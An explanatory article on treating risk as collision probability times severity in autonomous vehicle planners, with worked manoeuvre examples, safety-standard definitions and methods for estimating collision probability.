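# Risk as probability times loss in autonomous vehicle planning

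## What it means to define risk as expected loss

In autonomous vehicle planning software, the risk of a manoeuvre is the average loss to expect from it, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible collision by its severity and adding the results. Risk analysts in many other fields use the word in the same way, but a driver who calls a manoeuvre risky may mean only that it is likely to end in a crash. The difference matters because collisions range from a scraped bumper to a dead pedestrian, and because a vehicle in traffic seldom has an available manoeuvre with no chance of collision.

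### The planning loop

Several programs together drive an autonomous vehicle, which engineers call the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other vehicles. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. The planner uses that list to compute a trajectory, which is the vehicle's path over the next few seconds and its speed at each moment along it. Two trajectories can follow the same path and differ only in when the car brakes.

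Suppose an autonomous vehicle is coming up behind a cyclist on a two-lane street. The planner first predicts where the cyclist and the oncoming cars will be. The cyclist will probably hold a straight line but may swing out around a parked van, and the further ahead the prediction reaches, the more places the cyclist could be. Next the planner generates candidate trajectories: stay behind at the cyclist's speed, overtake with a metre to spare, or overtake with two metres to spare and one wheel across the centre line. It drops any that exceed the limits of the tyres or steering. It gives each of the others a score that combines progress, comfort, traffic rules and danger, and the vehicle starts along the one with the best score. A fraction of a second later, new sensor readings arrive and the planner starts again, so the vehicle usually drives only the first stretch of a trajectory before a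 new one replaces it. The score must still account for what happens well beyond that first stretch, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second and cannot always back out of an overtaking manoeuvre halfway through.

Some planners don't use a list of candidates. The controller in *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2023) solves directly for the best sequence of speed and turning commands. The ego vehicle starts with a reference path and a reference speed, neither of which is guaranteed to avoid a collision. At every time step, the controller predicts probability distributions for the position and speed of one other vehicle over a fixed number of future steps. It then looks for the commands that keep the ego vehicle closest to its references while the risk at each step stays under a set tolerance.

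A planner needs some measure of danger. The simplest is the collision probability, the estimated chance that a trajectory leads to contact with another road user or object. A probability-only planner uses just this measure, so it treats all collisions as equally bad. To use risk instead, a planner must also estimate the collision's severity and have a rule for combining the two estimates.

### From the everyday word to the expectation value

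The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five uses of the word that are common across technical fields. Risk can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen, as when people call lung cancer a major risk of smoking. It can mean the cause of such an event, as when they call smoking itself a health risk. It can also mean the probability of the event, as when they say the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%. People use the word in all three ways when they talk about driving. They call a collision a risk, call black ice a risk, and might say the risk of skidding on it is one in a hundred.

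The fourth use, which is the one relevant to a planner, defines risk as the expectation value of an unwanted event, meaning its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity. Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but the encyclopedia traces the practice of calling them "risk" only to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential American analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants. This has since become the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. The general public is largely unaware of it, which is one reason engineers and passengers can misunderstand each other when they discuss a "low-risk" vehicle.

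For a single bad event with probability *p* and loss *L*, the formula is:

*R = p × L*

Suppose a nuclear reactor has a 0.01% chance of a meltdown, which would kill 10,000 people. Defined as expected loss, the risk is the probability times the loss, 0.0001 × 10,000, or one expected death. "Expected" here means average. Any one reactor would kill either nobody or 10,000 people, but among 10,000 such reactors, one would melt down on average, which works out to one death per reactor. A hazard certain to kill one person has the same expected loss, so this definition treats the two risks as equal, which critics of averaging dispute.

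Most decisions involve more than one possible bad outcome. The risk is then the sum of the products:

*R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ*

The outcomes on the list must not overlap, or the same injury counts twice. The list should also include the outcome in which nothing happens, though it adds nothing to the expected loss because its own loss is zero.

In an invented example, loss is measured as harm, meaning injury to people on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst). Overtaking the cyclist carries a 0.1% chance of a light brush with a harm of 0.01, and a 0.01% chance of a hard impact with a harm of 0.5. The brush contributes 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 and the impact contributes 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, for a risk of 0.00006. The hard impact accounts for one eleventh of the collision probability but five sixths of the risk. If both collisions had a harm of 1, the risk would be 0.0011, which equals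 the collision probability. A planner that considers only collision probability therefore treats all collisions as equally harmful, and using their actual harms can reverse its ranking of two manoeuvres.

Real collisions do not come in two sizes. The other vehicle could be at any of a continuous range of positions and speeds, so Tolksdorf and colleagues replace the sum with an integral:

*Rₖ = ∫ s(z) pₖ(z) dz*

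In this formula, *z* stands for the positions, headings and speeds of both vehicles at time step *k*, *pₖ(z)* is the probability density of that state, and *s(z)* is the severity of a collision in that state. The integral covers only states in which the vehicles' outlines overlap. Positions and headings determine whether there is a collision, while the severity also depends on the speeds. As before, each possible collision counts in proportion to how likely it is and how bad it would be.

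Neither formula specifies the unit of loss. Risk is measured in expected deaths if *L* counts deaths, and in money if *L* is the repair bill. A risk figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what *L* includes.

The probabilities need similar caution. In the fifth use of "risk" on the encyclopedia's list, decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not. Strictly, only textbook dice and coins belong to the first group, so treating a practical problem as a decision under risk simplifies it. This is safest where there is a long record, as with the failure rate of a familiar component. A planner has no such record for its estimate that a particular cyclist has a 2% chance of swinging out. The estimate comes from a prediction model, and multiplying it by a loss does not make it more accurate.

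### What the safety standards say

Two international standards frame most discussion of road vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise without a malfunction, for instance because a camera system fails to recognise an unusual object or because the specification overlooked a situation. Poor decisions by a planner that runs exactly as programmed fall under ISO 21448.

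In ISO 21448, ISO (2022) defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, and credits the wording to the 2018 vocabulary of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018). Both texts are current, but ISO intends to replace them. The comment period on a working draft of the new vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026, and ISO has marked ISO 21448 for revision. The definition itself seems settled, since FAME's *Risk* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of terms for automated mobility, lists it as the current consensus.

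ISO 26262 also narrows the definition of risk by limiting harm to physical injury or damage to people's health. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that this excludes damage to property, which ISO's more general guide to safety terminology includes. A planner that counts dented bodywork as a loss is therefore measuring something broader than risk as ISO 26262 defines it.

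"Combination" is a looser word than "product", and the procedures in the standards rely on that difference. Under ISO 26262, engineers sort each hazardous event into classes for the severity of the possible harm, for exposure (how much the vehicle is in situations where the hazard could hurt someone) and for controllability (whether the driver or others could still prevent the harm). Exposure and controllability together take the place of probability. The three classes determine an integrity level, which sets how stringent the development measures must be. Engineers do not calculate an expected number of injuries at any step. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes this as managing risk implicitly, since the standard states neither how much risk is acceptable nor how much of it each measure removes. Controllability is also potentially problematic for a vehicle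 with no crew to control it, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes.

The initial risk evaluation in ISO 21448 is coarser still. It drops exposure and depends only on whether severity or controllability is zero. If either is, the manufacturer documents the evidence; if not, it must set criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable. A light injury and a death therefore get the same result. Putze and colleagues call the change a regression from ISO 26262 and find no rationale for it in the text. They also note that the clauses on evaluating risk never require manufacturers to quantify it.

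The standards therefore allow risk to be defined as probability times severity but don't require it, so a planner's designer has to defend that definition on other grounds. Several researchers have adopted it. Tolksdorf and colleagues quote the standards' definition and, inspired by it, define risk as expected severity. Putze and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by de Gelder and others that multiplies the expected values of exposure, severity and controllability for a whole class of driving situations.

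A planner's risk figure covers one trajectory over a few seconds, but a manufacturer arguing that a vehicle is safe needs a claim about its whole operation, such as a maximum probability of harm per hour of driving. That hourly probability depends on many things the planner never scores, including how often the vehicle meets difficult situations and how often its sensors miss something. Low risk figures on every chosen trajectory are therefore useful evidence for the manufacturer's claim, but they do not establish it.

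### Why some risk has to be accepted

A planner cannot avoid calculating expected loss by rejecting every trajectory with a chance of collision. An oncoming car that has kept to its lane for the last kilometre could still cross the centre line in the next two seconds, and a pedestrian could step off the pavement. In a realistic forecast, such events have small but nonzero probabilities. A planner that required zero probability of collision would reject every trajectory that passed another person, and in traffic that means nearly every trajectory that moves. It would also have to reject stopping, because a car standing in a motorway lane may be struck from behind. ISO 21448 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot complete its trip.

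When every option carries some risk, a rule that rejects them all leaves the vehicle without an instruction, but a planner can still rank them by expected loss. Salem and colleagues endorse the argument that a risk-based approach always recommends some action, whereas a set of conflicting rules may only expose the conflict.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road, and that making a vehicle extremely cautious in response sacrifices the mobility it was meant to provide. Risk can be reduced to a tolerable level but not eliminated. They contrast this relative notion of safety with an absolute one, under which any risk makes a thing unsafe, and they find the absolute notion in ordinary dictionaries and some legal writing. Engineers adopted the relative notion long before driverless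 cars. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk, on the principle that eliminating all risk is not practically possible (*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, 2018).

Tolksdorf and colleagues examined excessive caution in simulation by comparing their controller with a version that ignored probabilities and planned for the most severe possible collision. The worst-case version kept unnecessarily large distances and strayed further from its reference path and speed. Even moderate uncertainty about the other vehicle made it drive undesirably, and because it ignored how unlikely a collision was, its designers could not tune it to different tolerances for risk. The same problem would arise in a city, where the vehicle would be uncertain about many more road users, but the test gives little indication of how large the effect would be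 there because it involved a single moving obstacle and assumed perfect knowledge of the ego vehicle's own position.

Regulators have accepted that some risk will remain. Nolte and colleagues found that neither the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping nor the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles defines risk. Both define unreasonable risk as a higher level of risk, for the occupants or other road users, than in a manually driven vehicle with a competent and careful driver. The United Nations text adds that an automated system will be able to prevent only some of the collisions that such a driver could not.

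## How counting severity changes the ranking of manoeuvres

A planner that minimises risk can choose the manoeuvre that a probability-only planner ranks last. In an invented example, a van backs out of a driveway into the path of an autonomous vehicle on a two-lane road. Braking in lane has a 30% chance of ending in a collision, but the car would have lost most of its speed by then, so the harm would average 0.02. Steering onto the verge has a 10% chance of a collision, perhaps with a fence post, and a harm of 0.1. Swerving into the oncoming lane has a 4% chance of a collision, but it would be close to head-on, with a harm of 0.5. These harm values are assumed; a real planner would have to estimate them from factors such as impact speed.

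| Manoeuvre | Collision probability | Harm if a collision happens | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 30% | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Steer onto the verge | 10% | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | 4% | 0.5 | 0.020 |

A probability-only planner ranks swerving first, the verge second and braking last. A planner that minimises expected loss reverses that order. If 10,000 vehicles met the same van, braking would lead to about 3,000 collisions with a total harm of 60, while swerving would lead to about 400 collisions with a total harm of 200. Swerving would therefore cause about 2,600 fewer collisions but more than three times the harm, so a manufacturer that compared the planners by counting crashes would prefer the more harmful one.

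### The condition for a reversal

Take two manoeuvres, A and B, and suppose that A is more likely to end in a collision. A probability-only planner picks B. A planner that minimises risk picks A if A has the smaller product of probability *p* and severity *s*:

*p_A × s_A < p_B × s_B*

Dividing both sides by *p_B × s_A* gives the condition for a reversal:

*s_B / s_A > p_A / p_B*

For the ranking to reverse, B's collision must be more harmful than A's by a larger factor than A's is more likely. Braking is 7.5 times as likely as swerving to end in a collision, but the swerve's collision is 25 times as harmful, so their ranking reverses. The other two pairs also meet the condition. Braking is three times as likely as the verge to end in a collision, but the verge's collision is five times as harmful. The verge is 2.5 times as likely as the swerve to end in a collision, but the swerve's collision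 is five times as harmful.

The estimate of 0.5 for the swerve's harm would have to be more than three times too high before swerving became a better choice than braking. The two have equal risk when the swerve's harm is 0.15, since 0.04 times 0.15 is 0.006. Below that, both kinds of planner swerve. A smaller error would reverse the preference for braking over the verge. If the harm of the braking collision were 0.034 instead of 0.02, braking would have a risk of 0.0102, slightly more than the verge's risk.

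### When both planners agree

Severity makes no difference to the ranking if it is the same for every collision. In the integral for risk, a constant severity *s* moves outside the integral sign and leaves only the collision probability:

*R = ∫ s p(z) dz = s × ∫ p(z) dz = s × P(collision)*

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* that multiplying every trajectory's collision probability by the same number cannot change their order. But if the number depended on what was hit, with a harm of 0.1 for any car and 0.6 for any pedestrian, a planner that ranks trajectories by collision probability could disagree with one that ranks them by probability times harm.

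Ranking manoeuvres by collision probability alone and ranking them by probability times loss can also give the same order when severity varies. They agree whenever the less likely collision is also the milder one. If one trajectory is a hundred times as likely as another to end in a collision, the other's collision would have to be more than a hundred times as bad to change the choice.

*Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (Steppich and Gerdts, 2026) presents a recent probability-only planner. Each obstacle has an occupancy distribution, which gives the chance of finding it at each place and moment. The planner adds these distributions together, then totals the part that falls within a disc around the ego vehicle as it moves along a trajectory. Steppich and Gerdts interpret this total as the expected number of collisions, and the planner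 looks for a trajectory that keeps it low without too much steering and speed effort. A pedestrian and a lorry with the same occupancy distribution add the same amount to the total. Multiplying each distribution by a severity weight before adding them would turn the total into an expected loss. Steppich and Gerdts describe an earlier planner that does something similar, penalising collisions with people more than collisions with vehicles.

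Better probabilities can prevent many collisions even if the planner doesn't estimate severity. In *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018) studied cars hidden behind buildings and other vehicles. Their software scatters thousands of points along the stretches of road that the ego vehicle cannot see, gives each a speed and moves it forward by 1.5 seconds. The planner then adjusts its speed to stay away from places where many points end up. It uses the points' speeds only to predict where a hidden car might be, so a point that arrives at 12 metres per second counts the same as one that reaches the same spot slowly. In simulated left turns across traffic, this method cut the collision rate by a factor of 4.8 compared with a version that considered only visible vehicles. The study measured only the number of collisions,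 so it doesn't show how serious the remaining ones were.

In routine driving, ignoring severity may make little difference to a planner's choices, because many candidate trajectories differ only in timing or distance. Following a car at two seconds instead of three makes a rear-end collision more likely but barely changes its severity, so comparing probabilities gives nearly the same result as comparing risks. Because harm never exceeds 1, risk also never exceeds the collision probability. A planner that keeps the collision probability below one in a million therefore keeps the risk below one in a million, whatever the vehicle might hit. When the collision probability is 30%, this limit is almost useless because it guarantees only that the risk is no higher than 0.3.

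Small risks add up when a fleet of vehicles takes them millions of times, and even ordinary lane-keeping can divide them unequally. In a survey for *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles. The middle position minimised the total chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even though this made a collision slightly more likely. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. The shifts were small, about two of the 99 possible steps for each unit increase in the ratio of passengers. More than half of the 4,104 people who began the survey failed a comprehension question and dropped out, so the final sample may represent the wider population less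 well than the original one.

Shifting slightly towards the car with fewer people also lowers expected loss, whatever people prefer. At the midpoint, a small move to the right lowers the chance of hitting the left-hand car by almost exactly as much as it raises the chance of hitting the right-hand one. If the left-hand car carries five people and the right-hand car carries one, the move reduces expected deaths while barely changing the total collision probability. A planner that minimises only collision probability stays in the middle regardless of how many people each car carries.

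### How speed changes both factors

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) note in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* that higher speed leaves less time to react and increases the energy of an impact. Suppose a car brakes from 50 km/h and stops just short of a pedestrian. With the same braking from 60 km/h, it would hit the pedestrian at √(60² − 50²), or about 33 km/h, which is a serious collision. Any delay before braking would make the impact faster.

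Speed affects both the probability and the severity of a collision, so a planner that minimises risk has more reason to slow down than one that considers only probability. Tolksdorf and colleagues use a severity model based on kinetic energy, in which severity grows with the square of speed. If collision probability were proportional to speed, halving the speed would halve the probability and quarter the severity, cutting the risk to an eighth. Real collision probabilities do not follow this rule exactly, but the direction of the effect matters whenever a planner weighs danger against progress. For example, both planners might slow down for a blind corner, but the one that counts severity would slow down more.

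Accelerating to clear a junction ahead of crossing traffic may also make a collision less likely but more violent if it happens. Swerving can involve a similar trade-off. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019), Davnall explains that turning uses some of the tyre grip available for braking, so if the swerve fails, the car hits something at a higher speed than if it had braked in a straight line. The car is also more likely to skid or spin, which can expose its side to the impact instead of the front, where the crumple zone is.

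### When some collision is likely

When every manoeuvre will probably end in a collision, their collision probabilities differ little because none can exceed 100%. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 90% chance of a collision and another has a 100% chance. Since risk is probability times loss, the first is riskier if the loss from its collision would be more than about 11% greater.

One example from the literature on the ethics of automated vehicles involves a car that gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, second to avoiding other vehicles and third to avoiding objects. The car is about to hit another vehicle. Braking would make the collision slow and mild, while accelerating would give the car a 1% chance of avoiding it. The car may accelerate, because only avoiding pedestrians and cyclists takes priority over avoiding the other vehicle.

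A probability-only planner would also accelerate, because accelerating has a 99% chance of a collision and braking has a 100% chance. Suppose the fast collision has a harm of 0.4 and the slow one a harm of 0.02 (both figures are invented). Accelerating then has a risk of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, about twenty times the 0.02 risk of braking. The 1% chance of avoiding a collision would justify accelerating only if the fast collision were no more than about 1% worse than the slow one.

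Probability-only planning fails even more clearly when no manoeuvre can prevent the collision. If a pedestrian steps out within the car's stopping distance and there is no room to steer, braking hard and not braking both have a collision probability of 100%. Probability alone then gives no safety reason to brake, and if the planner's score also rewards a comfortable ride, it will favour not braking. *RACP* (2024), a paper on planning with contingencies, treats expected severity as most important when a collision is inevitable and the planner has to limit the damage.

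Some emergency systems, including the one that Arab and colleagues analyse, first try to avoid the hazard, then try to reduce the damage if avoidance fails. The switch has to happen early enough, because a car that uses its last few metres trying to avoid the hazard has less distance left in which to slow down.

### Planners that compare only severity

The opposite simplification is to treat the crash as certain and compare only the severity of each possible outcome. It comes from debates about the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Krügel and Uhl argue that ethicists who apply such dilemmas to autonomous vehicles set the accident probability to one, while engineers concentrate on minimising it. Each approach omits one of the two factors, probability and severity, that determine risk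 in ordinary traffic.

In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) built a planner that compares harm only when every available action would cause a crash. It first scores actions by progress, traffic rules and distance from other road users, and discards any that lead to a collision. If none are left, a separate procedure calculates each road user's harm from the change in that person's or vehicle's velocity and a number for physical vulnerability.

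This procedure still uses probability. A steering action typically has an 80% chance of working as intended and a 10% chance of turning out like each of the two neighbouring actions, and the planner averages the harm over these outcomes. But it treats a crash as certain and the positions of the other road users as known.

De Moura and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation in which the car swerves around two pedestrians and an oncoming vehicle suddenly appears in its way. They tried three ethical rules for choosing among the remaining actions, one of which minimises total expected harm. Under that rule, the planner chose an action with a total of 4.96, on a scale based on changes in velocity, while the alternatives scored between 9.96 and 10.57. However, the car later hit a pedestrian under all three rules. The speeds were too low for the available fatality data to distinguish between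 road users, so de Moura and colleagues gave everyone the same vulnerability. The test therefore shows how the procedure chooses between actions but is weak evidence of how well it would protect pedestrians.

Comparing severity alone would give the right answer in the van example, since braking leads to the mildest collision. But it would also favour braking if braking were certain to end in that collision and the verge had only a 1% chance of ending in one. Braking would then have a risk of 0.02 and the verge 0.001, so the planner would choose the manoeuvre with twenty times the risk. De Moura and colleagues avoid this mistake by looking for a collision-free action first, but their planner then chooses an action predicted to be safe, however severe the crash would be if the prediction were wrong.

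### The case for leaving severity out

A probability-only planner needs fewer contested inputs. It has to predict where people and vehicles will be, but not what an impact would do to them, and its designer doesn't have to specify how many broken legs are as bad as a death. *RACP* describes choosing a suitable severity measure as a separate research problem. Its formula accounts for the vehicles' masses and speeds and the angle of the collision, but not for the vulnerability of the people involved.

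Davnall gives reasons to doubt that a car could obtain the information needed for a detailed severity estimate. Its sensors view a crowd from the side and may miss people standing behind others. Clothing can hide differences in physique, and age is difficult to judge by sight. A planner that used people's health or criminal records would need constant access to personal data about everyone nearby, which would put their privacy at risk. Davnall also objects to using some of this information even if it were available, because that would make a person's right to life depend on their perceived worth.

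These objections do not apply equally to every kind of severity estimate. Davnall recommends that a car that cannot avoid hitting something brake in a straight line, largely because this reduces impact speed. Impact speed affects severity, but the car doesn't need to know who is in front of it to follow this advice. Davnall's main argument excludes collisions with other vehicles on the road, however, and when Arab and colleagues simulated a truck blocking a junction, emergency steering led to a lower average impact speed than braking alone. Still, a planner can take impact speed into account without ranking people by age or health.

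Leaving severity out still implies a judgement about injuries, because it treats a low-speed bump and a head-on crash as equally bad. In the van example, swerving is the better choice only if the head-on crash is less than 7.5 times as bad as the bump, which few people would accept if a designer stated it openly. The comparison behind a probability-only planner is at least as contestable as explicit severity values, and it is harder to notice and challenge because no number for severity appears in the software.

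Including severity can add very little computing time, so speed is a weak reason to leave it out. Tolksdorf and colleagues represented each vehicle as three overlapping circles and ran both calculations on a laptop. Estimating the collision probability took an average of 0.422 milliseconds, and estimating the risk took 0.430 milliseconds. They used a fairly simple severity model and did some of the work in advance, so a more detailed model could take longer. For a model of this kind, though, the difficulty is in choosing defensible severity values.

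## Estimating the probability of a collision

A planner estimates the probability of a collision in two stages. A prediction model first gives a probability distribution over another road user's position at a given moment. The planner then calculates how much of that probability falls on positions where the road user and the vehicle would touch. This calculation is a geometry problem with good solutions, so the errors that are hardest to remove come from the prediction model.

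### From a prediction to a probability

Nobody can know exactly where a cyclist will be in two seconds, partly because the cyclist may not have decided yet. A prediction model therefore outputs a probability distribution over the cyclist's future position and, in some models, heading and speed. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) uses a neural network for this. Its inputs are up to two seconds of past positions for the vehicle being predicted and those around it, plus an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it outputs an expected position and a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around it. The distribution can be wider in one direction than in another, for instance when a car's lane can be predicted more precisely than its distance along the lane.

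To get a collision probability, the planner places the ego vehicle where the trajectory would have it at the same moment. It then integrates the distribution over every state in which the two vehicles would overlap:

*P(collision) = ∫_C p(x, y, θ) dx dy dθ*

Here *x* and *y* give the position of the other vehicle's centre relative to the centre of the ego vehicle, and *θ* is the angle between their headings. The function *p* is the probability density over combinations of *x*, *y* and *θ*. The collision set *C* contains every combination at which the vehicles' footprints (their outlines on the road) overlap. Multiplying *p* by *dx dy dθ*, the size of a very small cell of combinations, gives the probability of that cell, and the integral adds up these probabilities over *C*.

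Speed does not appear in the formula, but it affects the result because a prediction model uses the other vehicle's speed to work out where that vehicle could be. Each integral covers one road user at one moment, so the planner repeats the calculation for every road user and time step, then combines the results.

### Sampling, one circle or several

For two rectangular vehicles, the integral generally has no exact formula if the position and heading of one are uncertain. The most general way to approximate it is Monte Carlo sampling. The planner draws thousands of possible positions and headings from the distribution, checks whether the vehicles overlap in each sample, and takes the share of samples with an overlap as the collision probability. If 300 out of 10,000 samples overlap, the estimate is 3%.

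Sampling works for any shape and any distribution, but its typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples. Sampling can also miss rare collisions entirely. If the true probability is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 samples contains a collision, and the planner would treat the trajectory as perfectly safe.

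Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, showed how the randomness in sampled estimates can disrupt a planner. They simulated the same overtaking manoeuvre eight times, with 1,000 samples per estimate and a 20% limit on the collision probability. Only the random draws differed between runs, yet all eight trajectories were different, with abrupt changes in speed and heading. In four runs, the planner became unable to find a trajectory that met its limits.

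A much faster method replaces each vehicle with a single circle that encloses it. Two circles overlap when the distance between their centres is no more than the sum of their radii, so the heading no longer matters and the collision set is a disc. With a Gaussian distribution, part of the remaining integral can be solved exactly, which leaves less to approximate. Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues timed this calculation at an average of 0.171 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 56.3 milliseconds for 10,000 random samples (*Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations*, 2024).

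Circles fit cars poorly because cars are much longer than they are wide. A circle that encloses a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide needs a radius of 2.46 metres, so it extends almost 1.5 metres beyond each side of the car. If two such cars pass in lanes whose centres are 3.5 metres apart, the gap between them is 1.5 metres, but their circles overlap. A planner that used these circles would treat ordinary oncoming traffic as a near-certain collision.

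Covering each car with a row of smaller circles gives a closer fit. For a car of length *l* and width *w*, the smallest radius that lets *N* evenly spaced circles cover the whole rectangle is:

*r = √((l / 2N)² + (w / 2)²)*

The table applies this formula to the two passing cars.

| Circles per car | Radius | Overhang on each side | Gap between the passing cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 m | 1.46 m | None (circles overlap by 1.42 m) |
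| 2 | 1.51 m | 0.51 m | 0.49 m |
| 3 | 1.25 m | 0.25 m | 1.00 m |
| 4 | 1.15 m | 0.15 m | 1.21 m |
| True rectangles | – | 0 m | 1.50 m |

With several circles the heading matters again, because turning the other vehicle moves its front and rear circles. For each possible position of that vehicle, the 2025 method finds the range of headings at which each pair of circles would touch. It merges overlapping ranges so no heading counts twice, then uses a formula to calculate the probability that the heading falls in the merged range. Only the integral over position has to be approximated on a grid. The ranges depend only on the vehicles' shapes, so the software can compute them in advance.

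With three circles per vehicle, this method was about 23 times as fast as taking 10,000 samples, and it always gave the same answer for the same inputs. When Tolksdorf and colleagues used it in the overtaking simulation, the planner produced smooth trajectories at all three levels of uncertainty they tried and kept further from the other vehicle as the uncertainty grew.

### Why circles overestimate the probability

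Each rectangle lies inside its circles, so whenever the rectangles overlap, the circles do too. The circles can also overlap when the rectangles do not, because they cover some space outside the cars. The collision set for the circles is therefore larger than the true one. A probability density is never negative, so integrating it over the larger set cannot give a lower collision probability.

Designers accept this overestimate because it errs on the side of caution. Random sampling can err either way, and an underestimate could lead the planner to accept a trajectory it should have rejected. The overestimate is also fairly small with enough circles. In a simulation of two cars passing in opposite directions, adding a third circle changed the estimate by up to about ten percentage points, while a fourth made little difference.

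Tolksdorf and colleagues also measured how far off the estimate in their 2024 study could be. They calculated an upper bound on the collision probability from two circles that covered the ego vehicle and a lower bound from two smaller circles that fitted inside it. The bounds were never more than 8 percentage points apart in a simulated collision at a junction, or 7 in a near miss.

A planner that overestimates every collision probability can still choose the more dangerous of two trajectories. The size of the error depends on how the vehicles approach each other, so it may be larger for squeezing past a car than for braking behind it. The planner could then reject the pass even when passing is safer. The guarantee of an overestimate also covers only the vehicles' shapes, so the estimate can still be far too low if the prediction model puts the other car in the wrong place.

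Geisslinger's planner integrates the predicted distribution over the ego vehicle's rectangle instead of using circles. It represents the other vehicle's shape by adding two more distributions, one for its front and one for its rear. This is quick, but it does not guarantee an overestimate, because the other vehicle can touch the ego vehicle with a corner while its centre, front and rear points are all outside the rectangle.

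### The cost of adding severity

In a 2026 paper, Tolksdorf and colleagues extended the method that uses several circles per vehicle from collision probability to risk. With three circles, estimating risk took 0.430 milliseconds, only about 2% longer than the 0.422 for collision probability alone. With two circles, the times were 0.258 and 0.252 milliseconds, respectively. These times are averages over 10,000 estimates with randomly varied positions, speeds and uncertainties.

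The difference is small because the program does most of the extra work in advance. It finds which pairs of circles touch at which headings and gives each combination a severity. This takes about 6.5 seconds with three circles per vehicle and 1.6 seconds with two. The program does this only once for each pair of vehicle shapes, so it can finish before the drive begins.

The basic calculation may still be too slow for some planners. A planner that compares 100 trajectories, each with five other road users at 20 moments, needs 10,000 estimates. Running them one after another would take 4.3 seconds, which is too long for a planner that starts again several times a second. It would have to discard most candidates with a faster check first or run many estimates in parallel. Leaving out the severity calculation would save only 0.08 seconds.

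### How errors in probability affect risk

Because risk is probability times harm, an error in the probability changes the risk by the same factor. If the true collision probability is 0.1% and the planner estimates 0.3%, a collision with a harm of 0.2 gets a risk of 0.0006 instead of 0.0002. If a trajectory could lead to several collisions, only the misjudged collision's contribution to the total risk is wrong by the same factor as its probability.

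If the estimated collision probability of every trajectory is wrong by the same factor, their ranking by risk doesn't change, although the error could push them all over a risk threshold. Unequal errors can change which trajectory the planner chooses. In the earlier example of a van backing into the road, swerving had a 4% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5, giving a risk of 0.02, and braking had a risk of 0.006. If the true chance of a collision when swerving were below 1.2%, swerving would be the better choice.

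Because risk is probability times harm, an error in estimating a collision's probability matters more when the collision is severe. Misjudging the probability by one percentage point changes the risk by 0.005 if the collision has a harm of 0.5, but by only 0.0002 if it has a harm of 0.02. A planner that minimises risk therefore depends heavily on its probabilities for severe collisions. Many severe collisions are rare, so there is little data for checking those probabilities.

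### Badly calibrated predictions

A prediction model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, when it gives a 99% probability that a pedestrian will be within a certain region, the pedestrian should be outside that region in 1% of cases.

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, checked this on recordings of pedestrians, with predictions up to 4.8 seconds ahead. One model they tested, Social-LSTM, is an established neural network that outputs Gaussian distributions. On average, its 99% regions contained the true position only about 89% of the time, so pedestrians were outside them roughly 11 times as often as predicted. Its 39% regions contained the true position about 54% of the time. The model therefore overestimated how often people would stray a little from the expected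 path and underestimated how often they would stray a lot. Underestimating large deviations is the more dangerous error for a planner that keeps its distance from the expected path.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the usual training method, which rewards a model for assigning high probability density to the position that actually occurred. They proposed a training objective that instead compares the full distribution of prediction errors with the one a Gaussian would produce. This raised the coverage of Social-LSTM's 99% regions to about 94%. Geisslinger's network is trained with the usual method, but the pedestrian results don't show how well calibrated it is for cars.

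Calibration was worse in locations outside the training data. For the newest model in the study, the gap between intended and actual coverage averaged 11 percentage points when the training data came from the test location and 20 when it came from elsewhere. The new objective reduced these gaps to 6 and 15 points. A vehicle entering a new city may face a similar problem.

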